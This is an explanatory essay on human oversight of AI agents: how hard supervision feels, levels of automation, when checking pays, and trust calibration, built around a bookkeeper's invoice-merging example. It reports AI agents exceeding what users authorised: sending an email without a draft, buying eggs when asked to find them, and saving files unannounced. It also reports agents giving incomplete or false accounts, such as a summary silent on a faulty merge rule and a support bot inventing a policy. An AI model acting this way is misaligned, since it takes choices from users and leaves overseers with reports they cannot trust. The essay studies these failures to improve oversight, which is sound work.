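# Perceived supervisory complexity and the feasibility of human oversight of capable AI

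## What it means to supervise a capable AI system

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, stop or overrule it. Engineers studied this kind of work long before present-day AI, in people who supervised autopilots, power plants and remote-controlled submarines. It has since spread to ordinary offices through AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps with tools, without a human instruction for each step. The person supervising an agent often has another job to do.

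Suppose a bookkeeper at a wholesale firm asks an agent to merge the customer accounts from two old billing systems, remove the duplicates and prepare the month's invoices, which have to go out that afternoon. After an hour, the agent returns a merged database, a folder of 900 invoices, a half-page summary and a record of its 140 steps. Around the sixtieth step, the agent adopted a rule that two accounts with the same company name and postcode belong to one customer. The rule is wrong for two pairs of accounts, and the summary doesn't mention it.

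Perceived supervisory complexity is how hard a user finds it to tell how much oversight an AI system needs, when to intervene and who is responsible. For example, a bookkeeper who uses an AI agent to prepare bills has to decide how much of its work to check and whether to step in while it is working or afterwards. If the agent bills a customer for somebody else's goods, she may not know whether she, her employer, the colleague who installed the agent or the company that built it is responsible. The phrase is a descriptive label, and no established scale has that name. The research behind it comes from engineering psychology, human-computer interaction, law and the philosophy of responsibility, where people have mostly studied parts of it under other names such as trust or workload.

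The bookkeeper's hour is longer than most real runs, at least in the published figures. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports a median uninterrupted run of about 45 seconds for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In January 2026 only one run in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, though that threshold was below 25 minutes the previous autumn. Even a short run leaves a long record. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of some 400,000 sessions, found that one user instruction set off around ten actions on average and sometimes over 100, and that each turn produced about 2,400 words of output. At that rate 140 actions would come with roughly 34,000 words, and the bookkeeper would need more than two hours of reading to check one hour of work.

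### Felt difficulty and actual difficulty

How hard a system is to supervise and how hard it feels to supervise can differ, which gives four combinations.

| | Supervision is in fact easy | Supervision is in fact hard |
|---|---|---|
| **It feels easy** | The agent corrects one address, and a glance at the account confirms it. | The bookkeeper opens five invoices, finds them in order and sends all 900. |
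| **It feels hard** | She reads the whole record of a task that a comparison of two totals would have settled. | She realises that she cannot judge the merge and asks for time or help. |

The top right cell is the dangerous one because nothing prompts the user to look further. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that participants' confidence stayed flat from task to task while their success at finding defects varied substantially. Across those tasks, confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well they had checked.

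The bottom left cell has a longer history. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a US National Research Council workshop about people who supervise automated machinery. They noted that an operator who does not trust a system may spend much additional time checking its low-level functions, even when the system deserves trust. The operator's behaviour depends on the system's perceived trustworthiness, whatever its actual reliability. Participants also used the phrase "perceived complexity" for the supervisor's experience, and conjectured that it grows with the number of translations the operator must make, for example from a signal on a display to its meaning, or from a rule to an action. The workshop did not test this conjecture, but it fits the bookkeeper, who would have to translate lines of database code into statements about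 customers.

Some of the perceived difficulty of supervising an AI system comes from how people check its work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Many went through every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that started from the system's strengths and weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades.

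Automation researchers have names for what happens in these cells. *Reliance* is acting on a system's output, and *overreliance* is doing so when the output is wrong. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, used "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, which false alarms commonly cause. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It is one of several causes of overreliance. A bookkeeper who distrusts the invoices but sends them anyway to catch the post is relying on the agent without automation bias. *Situation awareness* means knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. Our bookkeeper knows that the agent merged accounts but not what rule it used, so she cannot tell what the merge means for particular customers or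 foresee that next month's invoices will repeat the error.

### From operating machines to overseeing agents

The idea of the human as supervisor owes much to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. In the scale's best-known wording, the computer offers no help at level one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level six it gives the human a limited time to object, and at level seven it acts and then reports. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the human.

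Sheridan called the human's role supervisory control, by analogy with a boss who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. For Sheridan and Hennessy, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience for the next plan. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the door. With more complex machinery the supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once, so Sheridan and Hennessy set a demanding requirement for designers: the system should supply all the information a decision needs and no more, and should alert the supervisor to conditions that require attention. In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan listed diagnosing problems as a separate function and thought it senseless to expect one model to cover all of supervision, just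 as no one model covers all of management.

A single scale of levels also proved too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type of automation as the part of human information processing that the machine supports, and the level as how the human and the machine divide control.

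The bookkeeper's agent read both billing systems, compared the accounts and chose a merge rule without asking anyone, which puts those steps near the top of the scale. It waits for her approval before sending the invoices, which is level five. Her approval of the invoices does not cover the merge rule, and a single number for the agent's autonomy would hide that.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) goes further in criticising levels of autonomy. Such models borrow from the military strategist John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. According to the paper, the models concentrate on deciding and acting, while most of the complexity in Boyd's account lay in orienting, which means working out what kind of situation this is. The criticism fits our case fairly well, because the bookkeeper's difficulty is in seeing that the invoices might be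 wrong, rather than in deciding whether to send correct ones.

Software that makes single predictions came after the control room and before the agent. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the path from machines under direct command, through programmed and adaptive automation, to decision support, where the machine advises and the human makes the final decision. A radiologist who uses a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain gets a highlighted region and a probability. She can examine the scan and form her own view before she accepts or overrules the tool. The judgment may be difficult, but she knows what she has to judge and when.

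People supervise agents at several stages of the work. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described setting controls before they write a prompt, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing the result. The agent now does some of the planning that used to be the supervisor's job. In Anthropic's coding sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The bookkeeper's merge rule determines who gets which bill, even though it looks like a detail of how the work is done.

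Supervision also competes with the user's own work, whereas in Sheridan's control rooms it was the operator's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of an agent have to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and anticipating its possible consequences. The paper adds that developers of agents mostly measure success by task outcomes, such as speed and accuracy, and pay too little attention to what an overseer needs.

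### Possible and feasible oversight

Oversight is *possible* when a person has the authority and controls to correct or stop a system, and *feasible* when she can use them reliably with the time and attention she has. The bookkeeper's oversight is possible because she can halt the agent, discard the database and refuse to send the invoices.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic account of what else she needs. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), contains a shorter version, in which an effective overseer needs sufficient control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system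 for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the overseer and train her, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In our case nobody did. Before she can intervene, the overseer has to monitor the system, which requires that the relevant information is available, that she notices it, and that she interprets it correctly. The merge rule in our case meets the first of these conditions, since it appears at step 60 of 140.

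The framework has two groups of conditions for intervention. One, *oversight capability*, concerns the person, who needs authority and skill. The bookkeeper has the authority. She has some of the skill, since she knows the customers but cannot read the agent's code. Being unable to read code may matter less than it seems. Anthropic counted any user who knew the task well as an expert, such as an accountant who knew no Python but could state the reconciliation rules and catch a mishandled case. Sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, passing tests could count as verification, and a wrong merge rule can pass every test if none was written to catch it. Skill can also fade once the agent does all the merging, which is one of the problems Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation"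 in 1983.

Gaube and colleagues tie the next condition, willingness, to the overseer's tolerance for risk and her sense of responsibility. Deadlines make overseers less willing to intervene. One software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved an agent's requests without much thought, being "in a rush to deliver something". If the bookkeeper also believes that the technical department is responsible for the tool, she has even less reason to hold the invoices back. Her weakest point is situation awareness, the condition after that. She could improve it by reading the agent's account of its reasoning, but several practitioners in the same study skipped such accounts or gave up on them because they took too much time or contained too much information. The last condition is coordination. A colleague in sales may know at once that the merged accounts belong to different firms,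 but nobody has asked him. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk when they wrote down the roles in a hiring example, where two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

The second group, *intervention feasibility*, concerns whether an intervention is available and workable in the circumstances. Frequency matters because an overseer who must intervene often will struggle to keep it up. Had the bookkeeper approved every step, she would have made 140 decisions in an hour, one every 26 seconds, and Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Effort is the two hours of reading. Cost includes the delay to the invoices and the loss of the benefit she wanted from the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that effective oversight of agents in general, even where it remains possible, can be expensive enough to undermine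 the reason for using them.

The urgency of a correction can change within a single afternoon. Correcting the error before the invoices go out means rerunning part of the job, but correcting it afterwards means credit notes and apologies, and one customer may already have seen another's purchases. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states that a human in the loop does not provide meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that matters. Intervening also carries risk, since stopping the agent halfway through the merge could leave the database in a worse state than the faulty rule did. How often an error is beyond repair depends on the work. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as estimated by Anthropic's own model. That average is reassuring, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions that stopping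 the agent afterwards would not undo.

Gaube and colleagues use "feasibility" in a narrower sense than the distinction between possible and feasible oversight. An overseer for whom every intervention is easy and available will still fail if she lacks the skill or does not notice the problem, so feasible oversight in the broader sense requires both groups of conditions and successful monitoring. Gaube and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough, or whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another. They applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped to clarify roles and expose gaps, but they did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors. None of the four cases involves an office agent that has already taken 140 steps, and they concede that real-time oversight may be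 infeasible for systems of several interacting agents. They warn that keeping a human in place anyway can create an illusion of control, because the person is held responsible but lacks the means to prevent harm.

The bookkeeper can't read the whole record before the post goes, but she could ask the agent for a list of every pair of accounts it merged and scan it in perhaps ten minutes. She knows the customers well enough to have a good chance of spotting the two mistakes. But she would have to suspect the merge to ask for that list, and 900 tidy invoices give her little reason to.

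## Why a system that seems autonomous is hard to judge

The bookkeeper asked for a merged database and did not say how to match accounts. When the agent chose to match them by name and postcode, it used freedom she had unknowingly given it. A system's actual freedom depends on its permissions, its instructions and the gaps in them. *Apparent autonomy* is how independently the system seems to its user to act, and it can be higher or lower than the system's actual freedom. An agent that asks before it opens each file may seem to have little freedom even though it has access to the company's bank account. A chatbot that sends a greeting every morning may seem spontaneous although it runs on a timer. In both cases, a supervisor who goes by appearances will watch the wrong thing.

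### What makes a system seem to act on its own

Initiative is the most obvious cue that a system is autonomous. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for AI companions, chatbots that people keep as friends or partners. The add-on prompts the language model after a set period of silence and sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone, unless the output contains a marker for taking no action. The user gets a message she did not ask for and may well read it as a sign that the agent missed her. To supervise the add-on, she would need to know about the timer and that messages are sent by default, but neither appears in the message.

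An agent also seems independent when it makes choices that the user never specified. This cue is accurate, since the agent did have a choice, but it makes the limits of the task less clear. When the bookkeeper delegated the merge, they also unknowingly left the agent to decide what counts as one customer.

Fluent explanations affect how competent a system seems. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) distinguishes the range of abilities an interface shows from the range users attribute to the system. It cites a driving-simulator study in which greater transparency made an agent seem more intelligent, but treats the effect of a written rationale as an open question. A supervisor can accept a clear reason for a step instead of checking the step. If the agent had explained in its summary that it combined accounts with matching names and locations, the bookkeeper would have read an exact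 description of the error that sounded like good practice.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that describing an AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous. In the experiments, participants read about a fictional assistant and rated, for example, how far it could decide its own goals. If a warm manner has the same effect as a description of sentience, a developer can make an agent seem more autonomous without changing its permissions.

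The remaining cue is work that continues out of sight. Pulse, one of the companions that Feng and colleagues examined, periodically activates its model and lets it choose to explore, create, contact the user or rest. Even if the model rests, the software saves a short note about the episode, which the companion can mention later. Sentient, a task assistant, uses idle time to reconcile duplicate records and may revise its profile of the user, who then returns to different answers with no explanation for the change. Background work makes it unclear when the delegated task ended. It is also missing from what users mostly rely on to understand an agent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure about decisions and data use they couldn't see.

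### Open choices and invisible limits

Feng and colleagues studied apparent autonomy in two ways. They read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects: four companions, four task assistants, one system meant for both purposes and three reusable components. They also interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions, all recruited through one social media platform. Nine described their agents as romantic partners, and six had no programming experience when they began.

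In both companions and assistants, ordinary code triggers the model, for example when a timer goes off, and the model's output determines what happens next. The interviewees saw autonomy in what the model did after it was triggered. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, which moved her deeply. She knew that a program had woken it, but to her the search "was something he decided at that moment".

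Her account describes the software fairly accurately, because nobody had told the agent to look up the school. So learning how a system works need not make it seem less autonomous. People who love their agents have more reason than most to see intention in a web search, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common this reaction is among people who use agents for invoices. The code is better evidence on that point, because the task assistants had the same open choices.

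The projects also differed in how firmly they enforced a user's limits. Sentient's code holds back notifications during quiet hours. GAIA, another assistant, relies on a line in its prompt that asks the model not to repeat offers the user has declined. Users can't see this difference when neither assistant sends a message. An unwanted message from Sentient means its developers overlooked a situation, while one from GAIA means the model did not follow its instructions. In dylan-heartbeat, an unwanted message may not indicate a failure, because the add-on sends messages by default.

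Feng and colleagues conclude that users cannot tell from conversation whether code guarantees a limit or the model has only been told to follow it. They inferred this from the code without running it or testing whether users could guess. The problem probably extends to commercial products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which walked through five commercial agents, found that enforcement of users' limits ranged from the agent's best effort to checks in deterministic code. One of the companion builders learned this difference when her agent modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. She then restricted it to reading.

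### What students regretted delegating

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports reactions that romantic attachment cannot explain. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent of this kind. In a session of about 45 minutes, each student asked the agent to find a tuition deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two busy days, and pick out the final version of an assignment. After each task, they rated the agent on seven five-point scales and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky.

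Eight of the 20 students wrote that they were surprised to find a new file in their folder from the planning task, which had looked like the most harmless one. The schedule was useful, but the agent had saved it there without mentioning it.

The students reacted much more strongly to the email, which OpenClaw sent without showing a draft. All 20 objected. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks, and their trust fell to 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 for the others. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the user has no complaint about the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went beyond what she would have authorised.

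The definition does not quite fit the task, which was to draft and send the email. One student admitted asking for exactly that but still thought a safeguard should have held the email for review. This student, at least, recognized the limit of what they had delegated only after the agent had crossed it. A user in that position could not have specified the right permissions beforehand.

High stakes alone did not produce the effect. Choosing the wrong assignment file could hurt a student's grade, but that task scored like the low-stakes ones, presumably because the student could check the file before handing it in. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the email produced the effect because it reached another person and could not be unsent. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways, that everyone did them in the same order, and that another version of OpenClaw might have asked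 first. Although the students wanted the final say over the email, their ratings of how much supervision each task required did not differ significantly.

### Automation surprise

Pilots encountered unannounced actions by automated systems long before students did. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) define an automation surprise as a situation in which the automated flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. It begins when the crew is wrong about what the system will do. For example, the system may change its own mode because of its internal logic and sensor readings, while the crew assumes that the old mode still applies. Pilots who described such incidents asked what the system was doing, what it would do next and how they had got into that mode.

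Crews usually discovered the gap from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from their instruments. The aircraft might, for instance, fly through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then the crew might have little time to recover. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

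The schedule file fits this description well. The email does not, because the students knew what the agent had done and how it had happened. Pochampally and colleagues draw this distinction, which matters for design. A running log of file changes would have prevented the surprise over the schedule, but a log entry reading "email sent" would not have helped with the regret over the email. The bookkeeper will probably experience the older kind of surprise, learning of the merge rule from its consequences, as pilots learned of a mode change.

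### Uncertainty in recorded failures

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two public databases of AI failures for such breakdowns and collected 695 incidents. They sorted these into twelve types, and an incident could belong to several. Three of the types are especially relevant to a supervisor's uncertainties.

In 88 incidents, people did not know they were dealing with an AI or what role it was acting in. Customers of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, wrote to its support desk about a login fault and got a reply from "Sam". Sam was an AI agent, and it said the fault was caused by a policy of one device per user, which did not exist. Because the answer came through the official channel, customers took it as the company's position, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions.

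The most common type of incident was exceeded boundaries, with 261 cases. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen through a delivery service, charging about $31 to his card. "Find" can mean "tell me where" or "get me some", and a chatbot that could only answer questions would not have exposed the ambiguity.

In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error in time. An agent from Lovable, which builds websites on request, wrote a login check with reversed logic that blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Nothing prompted the supervisors to check, because the building tool had not reported a problem.

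These counts cover only incidents that journalists and volunteers recorded, which favours severe cases and consumer products, so they do not show how often agents fail. Wang and colleagues also argue that what a user can see, stop and undo depends less on the model's competence than on how the agent is set up, especially how much it does between points of human involvement. All twelve types occurred at both low and high autonomy, which fits their view. But their collection runs from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy incidents come from the later years, so autonomy and model capability increased together.

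### Is capability or poor display to blame?

If capability itself confuses users, more capable models will be harder to supervise, however carefully designers present them. But if the confusion comes from interfaces that don't show a system's limits and current state, designers can remove much of it.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued for the second view in the case of autopilots. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated silently until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. He compares this with a commuter aircraft that crashed in 1979 after its captain was incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer did not realise this because the captain hardly ever answered him anyway. He had the same trouble as the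 crew of the 747 even though no automation was involved, so Norman blames the lack of feedback. Norman also imagines the captain of the 747 handing the controls to a first officer, who would have remarked that he was having to correct more and more. The human pilot would be easier to supervise in this respect, despite being far more capable than a 1985 autopilot.

The most direct evidence about current agents comes from *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), which reconstructs 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents. Yan asked what boundary each person had relied on when letting the agent proceed, and where that boundary failed. In three episodes, the person had understood a control correctly and the software broke it. In 17, the control worked as designed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user, for example,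 had put safety rules in a project folder, but they loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool. The agent edited files another way, so the rules did not load, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

This supports the display explanation, but Yan selected cases in which somebody had expected a control to hold, so the sample naturally contains many misunderstandings about controls. It also cannot show how the same people would have done with a less capable agent. Some of the other episodes involved abilities that the user did not know about, such as putting the user's sign-in email address in the permanent record of a code change. Each ability that a developer adds to an agent is another that the user may not know about.

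Some evidence from aviation points the other way. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) reported full-mission simulations of the Airbus A-320, one of the most advanced automated aircraft of its day. Surprises persisted, and there appeared to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the system had more autonomy and its parts were more tightly coupled. The cause is uncertain because a new aircraft also differs from its predecessors in its displays. Norman himself thought capability was part of the problem. In his view, automation was intelligent enough to take over human work but not to comment on it as a colleague would, and making it either simpler or smarter would help.

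Agents can now write long comments, but the bookkeeper has no time to read them all. Woods and Sarter anticipated this problem when they distinguished the presence of data from *observability*, the work a person must do to extract meaning from the data. On balance, poor display seems to be a more immediate cause of misjudged limits than capability or freedom, though greater capability and freedom make the display harder to design because there is more to show. Poor display doesn't explain the sense that an agent has a will of its own, since the companion builders kept that sense even though they knew the mechanism.

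An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying them independently. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) offers a partial model. It varied whether an agent needed approval for every message, for sensitive messages only, or for none, but the main outcomes were privacy concern and trust. A fuller test would keep the approval rule constant and give people either a weaker or a stronger model, with either an ordinary display or one that marks which limits the code enforces and which of the agent's choices went beyond its instructions. Participants would then predict the agent's next action, state which limits would hold, and pick out the steps that needed checking. The marked display would fit the view of the multi-agent system builders interviewed in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), who said that users need to know a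 system's scope and limits more than its inner workings.

If poor display is the cause, the better display should make people as accurate with the stronger model as they are with the weaker one. If capability is the cause, the stronger model should remain harder to judge under both displays. The test should also vary the length of the task, because a display that flags two unrequested choices in a ten-step job could list forty in a 140-step job, and people could miss the merge rule among them.

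## How users decide how much to check

The bookkeeper could ask for the list of merged accounts and read it in about ten minutes. Whether she should depends on how likely a mistake is, how likely she is to spot it and how much harm it would do. Few people would work this out on paper, but doing so shows which numbers they have to guess, and some are much harder to guess than others.

### When checking pays

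A check is worth doing when *p × d × L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *d* is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, *L* is the loss the user avoids by finding it, and *c* is the time, effort or money the check takes.

Suppose a check costs $10 of the bookkeeper's time and finds 40% of errors. If one job in ten is faulty and a missed error costs $500, the check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.4 × $500 = $20, twice its cost.

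| Chance of an error (*p*) | Loss avoided (*L*) | Value of the check | Worth $10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $20 | Yes |
| 1% | $500 | $2 | No |
| 1% | $10,000 | $40 | Yes |

A more capable agent moves her from the first row to the second, where she can reasonably skip the check. Giving the agent more autonomy can move her to the third. While she sends the invoices herself, a wrong merge might lead to a credit note and some embarrassment. If the firm also lets the agent chase late payers and suspend their accounts, the same merge could lose it a customer. Between the first row and the third, errors become ten times rarer but twenty times more expensive, so checking is worth twice as much as it was with the weaker agent.

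Longer tasks also raise *p*. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, a job of 140 steps has a 13% chance of containing at least one error.

The value of *d* depends on what she looks at. If the merge rule spoiled two of the 900 invoices, opening five at random gives her about a 1% chance of seeing a bad one. Even with a 10% chance of an error and $500 at stake, that check is worth about 55 cents. Reading the list of merged pairs takes longer but would show her both mistakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of handing work to AI, similarly assumes that early checking catches conspicuous errors, while deeper checking requires more demanding work, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert.

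The calculation also assumes that the person who spends time on the check is the one who bears the loss. The bookkeeper has no time to spare before the post goes, while the loss falls mostly on her employer and its customers. A check can therefore be worthwhile for the firm but not seem worth her time.

### How long to keep looking

A user also has to decide when to stop checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks over time. After *V* minutes, the chance of having found an error that is there is *d* = 1 − e^(−*V*/*t*), where *t* is the average time needed to find it. If *L*, the loss from a missed error, is also measured in minutes, another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by *L*, is more than one minute. The best checking time is then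 *t* × ln(*pL*/*t*), where *p* is the probability that there is an error to find.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and finding it now rather than later saves 590 minutes. The best checking time is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are faulty and less than one minute if 1% are. If fewer than about 0.85% are faulty, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

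Whether the agent's error rate is 10% or 1%, a worker who knows that rate and checks for the best length of time lets an error through in about 0.85% of jobs. The better agent saves her time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work, because she checks less. Those errors become less frequent only once the agent is reliable enough that she stops checking, or if something else changes, such as errors becoming quicker to find.

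A worker loses more time by underestimating the error rate than by overestimating it. If she believes that the agent errs in 1% of drafts when it errs in 10%, she appears to save about 12 minutes per job but loses about 33 once the extra errors are counted. If she overestimates the rate by the same factor, she loses only seven. These figures depend on the assumed search curve, but Lijo proves that under any curve, a worker who underestimates the error rate checks for no longer than one who knows the true rate and lets through at least as many errors.

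Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings, and its instructions stated how often the drafting model made mistakes. When the instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment shows that a false belief about reliability can make a reviewer miss errors without any loss of skill, but human reviewers may not adjust their effort so sharply.

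### What people go by

People describing their own checking mention much the same factors as those in the formula. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of chatbot users, 38% said they always verified what the chatbot told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The stakes and the perceived risk of an error both influenced the choice. For example, one participant verified information for a university essay. Those who did not verify mostly seemed to lack the knowledge to do so. For them, checking takes a lot of effort and is unlikely to reveal an error, so skipping it can be sensible, although they are also the most exposed to a wrong answer.

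People seem to misjudge how often an agent fails. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on tasks they considered easy, such as shopping. Yet the shopping agent had the lowest accuracy per step of the three, at 87.5%. Participants presumably judged the task by how easy it would be for a person.

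The experiment also compared a single check at the end with checkpoints along the way, positioned using a mathematical model to minimise the expected total time. The checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5%. Almost all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time, while tasks with late errors took slightly longer. Six of every seven trials contained an error, so the saving would probably shrink or disappear with an agent that rarely fails.

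The freedom developers give their coding agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how independently their agents worked in eleven kinds of activity. As expected, more developers granted high autonomy for testing (53%) than for security (39%) or planning (34%). But the type of activity explained only 2% of the variation in the answers, while general differences between developers explained 28%. One would expect the task to matter more if users weighed the chance and consequences of errors each time. Much of the remaining variation may come from developers who vary autonomy by activity in their own ways, so the survey does not show that they ignore the task. It does suggest that two people with the same agent and the same job may check very different amounts.

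### Why a run of successes misleads

Experience ought to correct a bad guess about an agent's error rate, *p*, but only slowly. If tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After such a run, the highest plausible error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For long runs that value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who read that an operation had caused no complications so far.

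After 50 clean tasks, the error rate could still be as high as 6%, though it may well be far lower. At 6%, the $10 check on a $500 loss is worth $12, so checking may still save the bookkeeper money. She needs about 60 clean tasks to bring the upper limit down to her break-even point of 5%. If the loss is $10,000, the break-even point is 0.25% and she needs about 1,200. In Lijo's example, a worker would need 352 clean drafts before she could stop checking.

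The tasks also have to be actually free of errors. If the user's check finds only 40% of errors, 50 tasks in which she found nothing are compatible with an error rate of about 15%. Tasks she never checked are even weaker evidence, because they count only to the extent that an error would have come to light without her checking.

The rule doesn't hold when tasks differ in kind. If 45 of the bookkeeper's 50 clean tasks were address changes and only five were merges, the results would still be compatible with a 45% error rate for merges, because the address changes provide little evidence about that rate. The 900 invoices from one job are also not 900 independent trials, because a single merge rule affected all of them.

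*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how averages mislead when reliability is uneven. Gans compares the tasks a model has mastered to the pylons of a bridge. The longer the span between two pylons, the less reliable the model is there. A bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres has an average span of five metres. But a person crossing it spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span, weighted by distance walked, is 6.8 metres. A test that gives every span equal weight therefore makes the bridge look safer than it is for the walker. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Similarly, a better model can fail less often while its failures remain just as unevenly distributed.

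Relying on an agent is riskier when the user doesn't know its weak spots. A user who knows them can do those tasks herself or check them closely, and Gans finds that this can make a tool worth using even when it would be too risky to use blindly. Learning the weak spots takes a long time if tasks differ in many respects. A new version of the model may also change them, in which case a clean record with the old version may not apply to the new one.

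### Trust and its calibration

Without such records, people rely on trust. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which drew on research about trust between people, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, trust guides people when a system is too complex to understand fully, and it replaces supervision when they cannot observe the work directly.

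*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Trust needs *resolution* as well as calibration, so that a large difference in capability produces a correspondingly large difference in trust. It also needs *functional specificity*, so that it distinguishes between the system's functions, and *temporal specificity*, so that it follows changes over time. If the bookkeeper has one general level of trust in her agent, and that level matches the agent's average performance, she could still be too suspicious of its address changes and too trusting of its merges.

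Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust: a system's past and present performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. A run of successes provides information only about performance, and trust that rests on one kind of information can be fragile. The merge rule is information about process. If the bookkeeper had seen it, she could have distrusted this particular merge no matter how many earlier ones had been clean.

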